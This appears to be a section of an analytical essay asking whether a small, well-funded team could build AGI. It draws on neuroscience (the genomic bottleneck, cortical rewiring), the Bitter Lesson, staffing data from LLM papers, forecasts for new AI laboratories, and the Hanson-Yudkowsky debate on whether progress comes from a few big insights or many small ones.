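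The genome also contains what evolution found, but doesn't show how much searching it took. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* already compared choosing a child machine's design to evolution, and Turing hoped that an experimenter would be faster. In *A Dialogue on AGI*, one of two imaginary researchers complains that neural networks need millions of examples, while a child can learn what a giraffe is from one photograph. The other replies that the child starts with the product of millions of years of trial and error. If that is right, some of today's huge training runs may be doing work that evolution has already done for the child.

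### Inborn structure

The genome must contain rules that generate the brain's wiring, because it is too small to list every connection. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. It takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, so a full list of connections would take around 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), he argues that the brain is far from blank at birth despite this limit, because most animal behaviour comes from inborn wiring that evolution has compressed into compact rules. Foals walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt, so they have little time to learn these skills. Zador also argues that animals learn quickly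 because their inborn wiring prepares them to learn the right things. On this view, training an artificial network from scratch replaces both evolution and the learning an animal does after birth.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Zador, tested whether compact rules can encode skills. They trained artificial networks on various tasks and compressed the connections into a much smaller set of rules. Networks generated from these rules could do nearly as well as the originals before any training of their own, even when the rules were hundreds of times smaller than the connections, or more. So a small genome can hold a good deal of specific ability. Forty megabytes is enough for either a simple learning rule alone or one combined with thousands of inborn tricks.

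If Zador is right, step 4 of the argument still holds, because the program is short. But the program would be a compressed set of many particular rules, each of which evolution tested on real animals. Its developers would have to find those rules, and a person looking for one elegant principle might not find one.

### One learning procedure or many modules

Cannell describes the two rival views of the brain in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. The older one, evolved modularity, is popular in evolutionary psychology, whose founders described the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". There might be one program for recognising faces, one for choosing mates and one for watching out for predators. On this view, learning happens mostly within these programs and adjusts them.

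Cannell defends the view that the brain is built on a few general principles. He defines a universal learning machine as a system that starts with a weak preference among possible models of the world, a reward system that determines what counts as success, and a general procedure for learning. It has almost no content at first and learns its mental skills from experience, including better ways of learning. Cannell accepts that the brain's rough layout is inborn, along with a small library of simple circuits and reward machinery that he admits is "somewhat complicated".

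Cannell assigns most of the brain's learning to the cortex. Its parts look much alike under a microscope, with five or six layers of neurons nearly everywhere. The primary visual area has about 200 million neurons, but he sees no reason to think it needed more genetic instructions than a smaller area, since growth can repeat the same pattern as many times as needed. In his account, deeper structures called the basal ganglia act rather like a computer's central processor. They learn to route information between cortical areas, so that the same areas can serve many different tasks.

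Neuroscientists have known for a century that the same cortical areas appear in the same places and do the same jobs from person to person. Cannell grants that this seems to count against him and favour evolved modularity. But a uniform cortex could produce the same map, because the nerves from the eyes always arrive in one place and the nerves from the ears in another. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where the input changes.

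In the best-known case, Sharma and colleagues (2000) reported redirecting nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. Cells there developed a preference for lines at particular angles, which is typical of visual cortex. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether ferrets rewired this way see with the rewired area. They rewired only one side of the brain, and used the normal side to teach the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When they later showed a light to the rewired side only, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for lights. The rewired cortex gave poorer vision than normal visual cortex, and Cannell thinks the crude surgery may be the reason.

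People provide similar evidence. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans from 2011 showed that they process these echoes largely in areas that sighted people use for vision. Other blind people have learned a primitive kind of sight from a device that displays images as touch on the tongue. Our ancestors had no such device, so they can't have evolved a module for using it.

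But experiments on faces give mixed evidence about how much the brain's organization depends on experience. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (Arcaro et al., 2017) describes monkeys raised without ever seeing a face. They did not develop the usual face-selective areas, but they did develop areas selective for hands, which they saw constantly. *Visual experience is not required for the development of face-selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus* (Murty et al., 2020) reports brain scans of people blind from birth, taken while they felt 3D-printed faces. Their brains responded in about the same place as sighted people's do when they look at faces. Something other than visual experience must have determined that location, perhaps its inborn connections to other regions.

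Makin and Krakauer (2023) go further in *Against cortical reorganisation*. They re-examine ten classic cases of rewiring, including the ferrets, and argue that none shows an area taking on a truly new function. In their view, the areas already had a hidden capacity for the work, which the change of input or a lot of practice brought out.

The evidence fits a compromise better than either extreme. Cortical areas seem to share a learning procedure that can handle many kinds of input, while inborn connections determine what input each area receives and where it sends its output. This is encouraging for a small team, which might need to find only one learning procedure and a plan for connecting its copies. Training could then supply the contents of each area. The compromise is less encouraging than Cannell's view, though, because nobody knows how detailed the plan has to be.

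### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes draws the boldest conclusion from the cortex in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has discovered and which LLMs lack. He treats the cortex as proof that this core exists, because its roughly 100 million repeating units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out with random settings. He adds that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, and that our ancestors on the African savannah had no need to design rockets, yet the brain design that evolved there could learn farming, science and rocketry without modification.

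If the core exists, the team wouldn't have to enter the AGI's knowledge or integrate separate modules for each task, which were two of the reasons hand-built systems took so much work. Byrnes expects that nobody will have to do new research to fit AI to each kind of work, such as industrial design. An economist might expect people to do this research, and many AI researchers expect future AIs to do it. But the world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and when one of them wants to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control, they work out how within a few hours. An AGI with the same core would do the same.

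Byrnes argues more convincingly that such an algorithm exists than that LLMs lack it. He says he won't argue for his belief that LLMs can never reach superintelligence. LLMs, too, are short programs that learn most of their abilities, and they have picked up far more skills than their designers planned. So there might be more than one short program for general intelligence, and the cortex doesn't show which one people will find first.

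### Short and hard to find

The number of possible programs doubles with every additional bit. Eleven kilobytes is about 90,000 bits, so there are around 2^90,000 programs of that length. Franz notes that trying them all in order of length is rarely practical. Özkural's example showed that even a 400-bit solution is far beyond what such a search could find. People looking for a short program therefore need clues that rule out almost all candidates at once.

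The brain offers useful clues only if people can understand them. *A Dialogue on AGI* uses the term "legibility hypothesis" for the idea that the algorithm in the genome is intelligible enough for people to work out and rebuild. Gottfried, who believes it, points to the interpreter for the Python programming language, a complicated one-megabyte program that one person wrote. Edmund answers that this shows what people can design from their own ideas, whereas evolution had no reason to make its designs easy to understand. Gottfried gives the hypothesis a 95% chance and Edmund gives it 1%, but neither has much evidence for his number.

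Byrnes's earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, collects several real examples that support Edmund. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit from 37 logic gates. The circuit did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts, apparently by exploiting stray electrical effects, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Lobsters and their relatives have a cluster of about thirty neurons that produces rhythms for the stomach. Researchers have mapped its connections and studied it for decades, but they still can't fully explain how it works.

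Byrnes replies that builders need to know what a circuit does but can ignore how it does it. The lobster's neurons produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of Python. He expects the same to hold for the cortex, because anything it does to make better predictions or choose better actions should be explainable in those terms. He is much less confident about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, where he locates our instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others, and there may be no simple description of what it computes. Byrnes doubts that builders need to understand these instincts to make an AGI, though he thinks doing so would help them make a safe one.

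This reply works for the lobster, because a rhythm is easy to produce once you know that you want one, but it is less convincing for the cortex. Neuroscientists have long known roughly what the cortex achieves, yet Byrnes himself says that there are dozens of theories of what its layers do, all in disagreement, and that the simulations based on them are toys. A short description of what a system does can therefore leave nearly all of the work of discovering how it does it.

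LLMs show the same gap between the length of a method and the work of finding it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, says that a thirty-page guide could convey much of how they work, although finding this out took many years of research. Carmack's estimate therefore applies mainly to copying a known method. Once somebody has published a method of 30,000 lines, a few programmers can reproduce it. In the Dallas Innovates interview, Carmack put his own chance of discovering such a method at "a couple percent" and said it would be hubristic to expect to beat the large laboratories.

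### Would someone have found it already?

The core of intelligence would be worth trillions of dollars, and thousands of clever people have looked for something like it. Critics such as Christiano infer that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

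His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Alpöge got it by patiently prompting an unreleased model. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that the work took months of repeated guidance from an expert. The last stretch was fast, and the timeline in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that had worked on a simpler problem. After that, he said, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

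The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It was about seven times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting unused code, but could remove only about 8% (Jay, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

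The proof confirms the most relevant part of Byrnes's reply. Many brilliant people badly wanted a solution, and their failure to find one for more than 160 years was poor evidence that none existed. Forecasters also misjudged how close it was. Mowshowitz notes that predictions on the site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July and to about 2035 just before the announcement.

Byrnes had also suggested that the proof might turn out to be simple, but so far it hasn't. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks it down into one hard estimate about sums over prime numbers and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the hypothesis. Mathematicians' short accounts cover the easier steps. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a brief derivation but does not prove the arithmetic bound it depends on. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude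 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide that reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Someone may yet find a short proof, since the first rewriting took only five days. For now, the Riemann hypothesis is a hard problem with a long solution, so Pearl's framework is the better example of a simple idea that people took decades to find.

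The proof also suggests why a discovery can come late. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Nobody, however clever, could have written it in 1950. Byrnes makes a similar point about nuclear chain reactions, which had to wait for nuclear physics, and suggests that the next kind of AI may also be waiting for some missing piece of understanding. If so, a small team might make the final discovery, but it would depend on a great deal of earlier work by other people, which it could do little to speed up.

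Byrnes's view of who will make the discovery has held up worst. He expected LLMs to help researchers only as software libraries and search engines do, and he doubted that they would discover the next kind of AI. Claude did much more than that for Alpöge. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because Lean can check a proof at every step, whereas researchers have to train a new learning algorithm to test it, and a promising one may do badly at a small scale. Still, it is now hard to be confident that a human will discover the core, if there is one. Byrnes also isn't sure it matters who does, since the world would face the same algorithm either way. But it matters for a small team, because if AI can do the searching, the team with the most AI labour has an advantage that talent alone may not overcome.

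### "The Bitter Lesson"

Another argument for general principles comes from the history of AI rather than from biology. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, described a pattern he saw repeatedly over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while and was satisfying. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that could use more computing power overtook their programs.

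One of Sutton's examples was chess, where the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision changed in a similar way, as Clune's account also shows. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should stop trying to write them down and should instead build only the methods that can find and capture them. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

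The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that the successful systems had not learned everything themselves. People had designed the image-recognition networks, labelled their training images, and built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. This is a fair correction, and it resembles Zador's point about brains, but the human work Brooks describes is different from writing out facts one by one. An assumption about position takes a few lines of code and applies to every object, while Cyc's staff had to write separate assertions about particular things, such as noses.

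Sutton's lesson is about what happens as computing gets cheaper. He blamed the repeated mistake on researchers who worked as though their computing power would stay the same, in which case human knowledge would be one of the few ways to do better. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a fixed budget buys sixteen times as much after ten years, and the general method eventually wins. Before then, the specialised program may well be ahead. So a small team could have the right general method and be unable to show that it works, because it can't yet afford to run it at the necessary scale. Byrnes thinks his core would avoid this problem because it would need very little compute. The general methods in Sutton's examples won only when somebody could afford to run them on much more powerful machines.

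## How many people language models have taken

LLMs are the best available test of whether a short learning program is enough for a small team to take the lead. The design of their core program has been public since 2017, yet the strongest models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which employ thousands of people. Most of those people must be doing something other than writing the core program. A team of fifty would have to do that other work itself, buy it, or find a way to manage without it.

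### The short program

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all LLMs, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They built it to translate between languages. The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A step called attention then lets each token take in information from the others. In "The box is in the pen", for example, "pen" can take in information from "box", which helps the network treat "pen" as an animal pen.

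For every token, the network calculates three more lists of numbers. The query represents roughly what information the token needs, the key represents what it has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The network compares each query with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to take an average of the values:

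Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Long keys tend to produce very large scores, which almost stop learning, so the formula divides the scores by √d. After attention, a small network processes each token separately. The design repeats these steps in each layer. The original translator had six layers in each half, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 126. With standard software libraries, a programmer can write the whole design in a few hundred lines.

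Eight people wrote "Attention Is All You Need", and they trained their best translation model in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. So a small group can make a discovery that a whole industry later uses. But the idea was only part of the work. According to the paper's footnote on who did what, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the older design with attention, Niki Parmar built and tested "countless model variants", and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on new software that greatly sped up the research.

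### What the staff do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 only to predict text. Their paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describes the method as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of an earlier model. Its list of contributions credits two people with collecting and cleaning the data, and seven with implementing the model and its training software.

Four years later, building an LLM was a much bigger job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) is one of the fullest public accounts of how a large company does it.

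Meta's staff began by gathering about 15 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. They wrote their own program to extract the text from web pages, removed sites full of personal data or adult content, and deleted duplicate addresses, documents and lines. When they checked the results, they found that deleting repeated lines removed a good deal of high-quality text along with website menus, but tests showed that it helped overall. They also trained small models to grade pages for quality, and others to find which mixture of subjects worked best. They settled on about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. None of these steps requires deep insight, but people have to think of each filter, write it and test it.

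The architecture took less invention. Meta kept the standard Transformer with a few small changes, and credited its gains mainly to better data and larger scale. Choosing the model's size was harder, because the company could make only one full-scale attempt at a time. Staff trained many small models, fitted a curve to the results and extended it to a training run 3,800 times larger than any of the trials. They estimated from the curve that the model should have 402 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and built one with 405 billion.

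Other companies have changed the design more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two new forms of attention that compress what the model stores about earlier parts of a text. When the text is a million tokens long, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory for this stored information. DeepSeek's engineers had to write a lot of software to make the new parts run quickly.

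The main training run used up to 16,384 GPUs, and a single failure could force the whole job to restart. Over one 54-day period, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. One slow chip could hold up thousands of others. When all the chips paused or started together, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts. Yet staff had to do significant manual work only three times, because they had written software to handle the other failures. Over 90% of the time went into useful training. The original Transformer team trained on a single machine and had no comparable problem. A small team could avoid some of this work by renting a cluster from a company that had already done it.

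The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant has changed more than any other stage. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of it. In each round, annotators talked to the models, compared two answers, and marked how much better one was on a four-step scale. They could also edit the better answer. Staff used these judgements to train a second model that scores answers. The LLM then wrote 10 to 30 answers to each question, the scoring model picked the best, and the LLM was trained on those. DeepSeek-V4 went through a more elaborate process. Staff trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or acting as an agent, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

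Testing also takes people, partly because developers shouldn't evaluate their own work. Meta had a separate team prepare the training data and gave it strong incentives to keep test questions out. Only a few researchers, none of whom worked on developing the model, could see and run the human evaluations. A team of twenty would find it hard to separate these jobs.

Finally, a company has to run the model for its customers, which requires more engineering, as well as sales, support and legal staff. A laboratory that only wanted to build AGI could skip most of this.

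### Counting the authors

The number of people credited on LLM papers has risen steeply. *When a Paper Has 1000 Authors* (Guo, Song and Zhang, 2025) counts the people credited on the Llama 1 and 2, Gemini 1.0 and DeepSeek-R1 papers, among others. The Llama 3 figures below are from Language Log's *AI Hyperauthorship*, and the Gemini 2.5 figure is from Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. The bibliography of *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) names more than 100 authors for Kimi K2, made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

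| Model | Year | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| Llama 1 | 2023 | 14 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 2023 | 1,361 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 533 (222 core, 311 other) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 194 (18 core, 176 other) |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | more than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | 3,295 |

Team sizes have grown far more slowly than training compute. Llama 3 took about 1.7 million times as much compute to train as the largest model in the Transformer paper, but its paper credits 67 times as many people.

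The Llama 3 contributor list is unusually informative because Meta published its rules for classifying contributors. The 222 core contributors worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration, and the 311 others for at least a fifth. If they all worked full-time during those periods, their combined effort was equivalent to at least 210 or so people working from start to finish (222 × 2/3 + 311 × 1/5). If every core contributor stayed throughout and everyone else worked for just under two-thirds of the project, the total would be about 430. A team of fifty would therefore need four to nine times as long to do the same work. It could save time by doing less, since the Llama 3 project included three sizes of model and experiments with images, video and speech.

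Most author lists are much worse guides to effort. Companies don't agree on who belongs on them, and even careful readers can disagree about the total. Guo and colleagues counted 559 people for Llama 3, while Language Log counted 533. *Gemini* (2023) drew on staff from many divisions of Google. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the work of "over 3000 individuals", including operations staff. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits more than 120 people in business and compliance alone, more than twice as many as in a small team. The order of names may not show who contributed most either, since the initials of the first 43 names on *Gemini 2.5* spell a hidden message.

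The lists also leave people out. GPT-3's 31 authors built on an earlier OpenAI model and on Google's Transformer. Someone who joins a project for a few weeks may get the same credit as someone who spends two years on it, while a contractor who writes training examples may get none. So although the table shows that large companies assign many people to LLMs, we can't infer from it how many they need. Llama 1 suggests that they sometimes need few. Its paper has 14 authors, and a version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests. But those authors could use Meta's computers and build on three years of other people's progress.

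### What groups of about fifty have built

More recently, several groups near the upper size limit for a small team have trained large models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 contributors to a government-supported South Korean model. Twenty worked on data, 18 on the model, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance. That split fits the Llama 3 account, in which preparing data took at least as much work as designing the network.

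*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names 52 people, 40 of them at the Korean company Upstage and nearly all the rest at universities. The American start-up Arcee AI trained its open model Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the cluster belonged to an outside firm, so Arcee did not have to build or own the most expensive part of the project.

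So about fifty people can train a large LLM from scratch if they can get the chips, but the leading open models come from larger groups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Even those models have trailed the best closed ones. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was about three to six months behind. Of the four feats, the small groups have mostly managed copying, with some improvements of their own.

### Human knowledge comes back as training data

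The annotators' work partly resembles what Lenat's staff did for Cyc. In both cases, people supply content by hand and developers look for gaps to fill. For mathematics, Meta's staff listed skills, identified those where the model was weak, and asked people to write questions on them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) credits data annotators as a separate group of authors.

Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI now recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write examples and tasks for AI laboratories. To train an agent to do accounts, for instance, a laboratory needs realistic accounts for it to practise on and a way to check its work, both of which an accountant can provide.

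This can require a lot of labour. Grattafiori and colleagues mention "millions of human instructions and preference judgments". If there were three million, they would have taken 200 person-years at the average pace of Cyc's staff, which was 15,000 entries per person-year. The actual pace may have been very different, but a laboratory with fifty employees could clearly be relying on several times as many people outside it.

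Lenat was right that people would still need to write some knowledge down for a machine, and that it would be worth paying experts to do it. But they wrote a much smaller share than he expected. The average comparison in Llama 3's preference data is about 1,040 tokens long, so three million of them would come to roughly 3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the text the model had already been trained on. People wrote only a small part of those tokens, since the average question was about 45 tokens long and models produced the answers.

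The order is also the reverse of Lenat's plan, because LLMs read first and people then correct what the models have learned and add what is missing. The annotators can use ordinary language instead of translating their expertise into logic, which makes it far easier to find people who can do the work.

The amount of human-written content needed for a given ability may also be falling. By 2024, models had generated most of the data for Llama 3's further training, and DeepSeek-V4's final model learned from specialist models. New abilities still tend to need new material from people. A small team with plenty of money can pay an outside company to find the experts, so this is more of a cost than a staffing problem, but the team still needs someone who can tell good training data from bad.

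### The new laboratories

Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into new companies founded by well-known AI researchers. The clearest example of a small, well-funded team is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), founded in June 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, a GPT-3 author and former chief scientist of OpenAI. SSI has about 50 people and has raised about $8 billion, or $160 million per person, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. More than half of the money is a $5 billion investment by the chipmaker Nvidia, which Seetharaman (2026) reported in July in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*. SSI has no product and expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

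Reflection AI is following a more familiar path, having raised about $4.6 billion and grown from roughly 60 people in the autumn of 2025 to about 230 a year later, so it is no longer a small team. In October 2026 it released its first open model, Beam 1.0, which scored 30 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, when the fifth-best model scored 54. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling, a model that scores about 25 on the same index.

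Two other companies doubt that LLMs are the way to AGI. David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, started Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn by trial and error instead of from human writing. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion, before it had a product. AMI Labs, founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, is working on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. It has raised about $1 billion.

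FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has estimated when each of these laboratories will first have a frontier model. It also included Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean founded in August 2026 to automate research. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so "never" means FutureSearch gives at least a 10% chance that the laboratory will never have a frontier model.

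| Laboratory | Money raised | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | over $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | still raising its first round | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
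| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The smallest of these teams relative to its money has the earliest forecast date, and FutureSearch gives it about a 10% chance of reaching the frontier by November 2027. But the ranges are so wide, almost twelve years for SSI, that the medians mean little by themselves. Outsiders can judge SSI by little except its money, chips and staff, because it publishes no models.

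The test for a frontier model also favours companies that make LLMs. If a laboratory releases models, one of them has to rank in the top five on a recognised index. If it releases none, reporting and independent experts have to establish that it has something equally good. A world model could be a great advance and still do badly on an index that tests text. Silver's systems might score poorly on such an index until late in development, even if the method works. FutureSearch acknowledges that AMI's success would barely show up in its measures. The dates for Ineffable and AMI are therefore poor evidence about whether their methods will lead to AGI.

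FutureSearch also predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence by the time any of the six has anything serious. It expects superhuman AI around 2031, which is also its median date for SSI's first frontier model. This is a reasonable worry for the laboratories that make LLMs. Reflection, for example, has several times SSI's staff and billions of dollars, and its first model is still far from the top five. For Ineffable and AMI, the prediction depends on LLMs reaching superintelligence, which LeCun doubts. If he is right, the large companies' lead in LLMs may be worth much less than it seems.

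### Know-how

A new team can learn a lot from published work. Meta published how fast Llama 3 learned at each stage of training, how staff divided the model among the chips, and what caused each hardware failure. DeepSeek publishes detailed designs with its finished models, which anyone can download and study. Publications like these are a large part of why small groups can now build things that no one could in 2020.

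But companies keep some of their methods secret, and other knowledge is hard to put in a paper. Grattafiori and colleagues considered their organisational decisions "pivotal" and wrote that technical papers rarely discuss such decisions. Meta's staff changed the mixture of data several times during the main training run, partly because they found some of it was worse than they had thought. Another team can read about those changes but will still have to find the faults in its own data.

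DeepSeek's engineers had a similar experience with a promising way of connecting the layers of a network. It often made training unstable when they stacked many layers, so a very small trial might not have revealed the problem. They solved it by preventing the connections from amplifying signals as they pass from layer to layer. Others can now use the published solution without repeating the work, but a team that tries a new design will meet problems that nobody has described, so this kind of experience matters more to them than to a team copying an existing design.

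People take their experience with them when they change jobs. Six of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, including the first two named, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic within a year of its publication. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a similar move. Four of the six had worked at Google DeepMind, three of them with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. Even a laboratory founded on one researcher's idea needs people who know how to run a big project, and only some of the six are there for their scientific ideas. Chris Apps organised large research projects at DeepMind, Lasse Espeholt is in charge of computing and engineering strategy, and Heather Gorham works on computing, fundraising and operations.

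A small team can therefore hire much of the experience it lacks, if it can persuade the right people to come. FutureSearch could confirm only two people at SSI who had been senior employees of the three leading laboratories, and its median forecast for August 2027 is three, compared with 14 at Reflection. SSI is secretive, so it may have more experience than outsiders can see. But it has about fifty people to cover everything from data to broken chips, so it may depend on one or two of them for some essential skills, and rivals can try to hire them too. AI agents could take over some of this work.

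## Few large insights or many small improvements

A laboratory of fifty people has its best chance if advanced AI depends mainly on one or two ideas, since any good enough researcher might have them. If it depends instead on thousands of small improvements, whoever collects the most will probably lead.

Suppose a method 21,000 times as efficient as the present one is possible. A thousand improvements of 1% each would be enough to reach it, because 1.01^1,000 is about 21,000. A small team that found twenty of them a year would need fifty years. A hundred such teams that shared their results and never duplicated each other's work would need six months. But if a single idea provided the whole gain, one team could find it, keep it secret and be far ahead of everyone else.

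Hanson made a similar point about competition in general in a 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He listed conditions that affect how far the best firm in a market gets ahead of its rivals. "Lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, widens the gap. Leaks of information and shared standards narrow it, because they help the other firms copy the leader.

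### What Hanson and Yudkowsky argued

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext, email, video conferencing and a computer mouse, which the audience had never seen before. Engelbart understood the importance of such tools years before almost anyone else, yet they did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

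Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did too little to speed up their own improvement, whereas an AI that could redesign its own thinking would get more out of each discovery. He also objected to treating researchers as interchangeable. He wrote that ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, although both groups put in 10,000 person-years.

Hanson replied that if an AI project found twenty deep insights in a row, and each doubled the system's effectiveness, the total gain would be 2^20, or about a millionfold. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the rest of the world from a small start. In 2011 Yudkowsky estimated that "about ten more insights" of the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality separated researchers from human-level AI. He based this on comparing what an encyclopedia of cognitive science explained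 with what it left unexplained, and he admitted the estimate was mostly intuition. Later in the debate he said that one or two insights might be enough for an AI to pull ahead.

Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful designs for minds remain undiscovered. Hanson summarised and answered them in *Debating Yudkowsky*.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others | Clever people may marry each other, skills may support one another, or brain chemistry may vary; there is little reason to think clever people have a different design |
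| People make many systematic errors in reasoning | Any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in real decisions |
| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees | Humans could accumulate culture, and chimpanzees could not copy them |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Many humans can't either, and chimpanzees fail at simpler jobs because they refuse to take orders |
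| The invention of science led to progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with each other, but no change to their brains |
| Researchers who aim for AGI focus on architecture and share little content | They are a small community, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

The argument from test scores is probably the weakest. It also fits badly with Yudkowsky's own view that healthy people all share the same complicated mental machinery.

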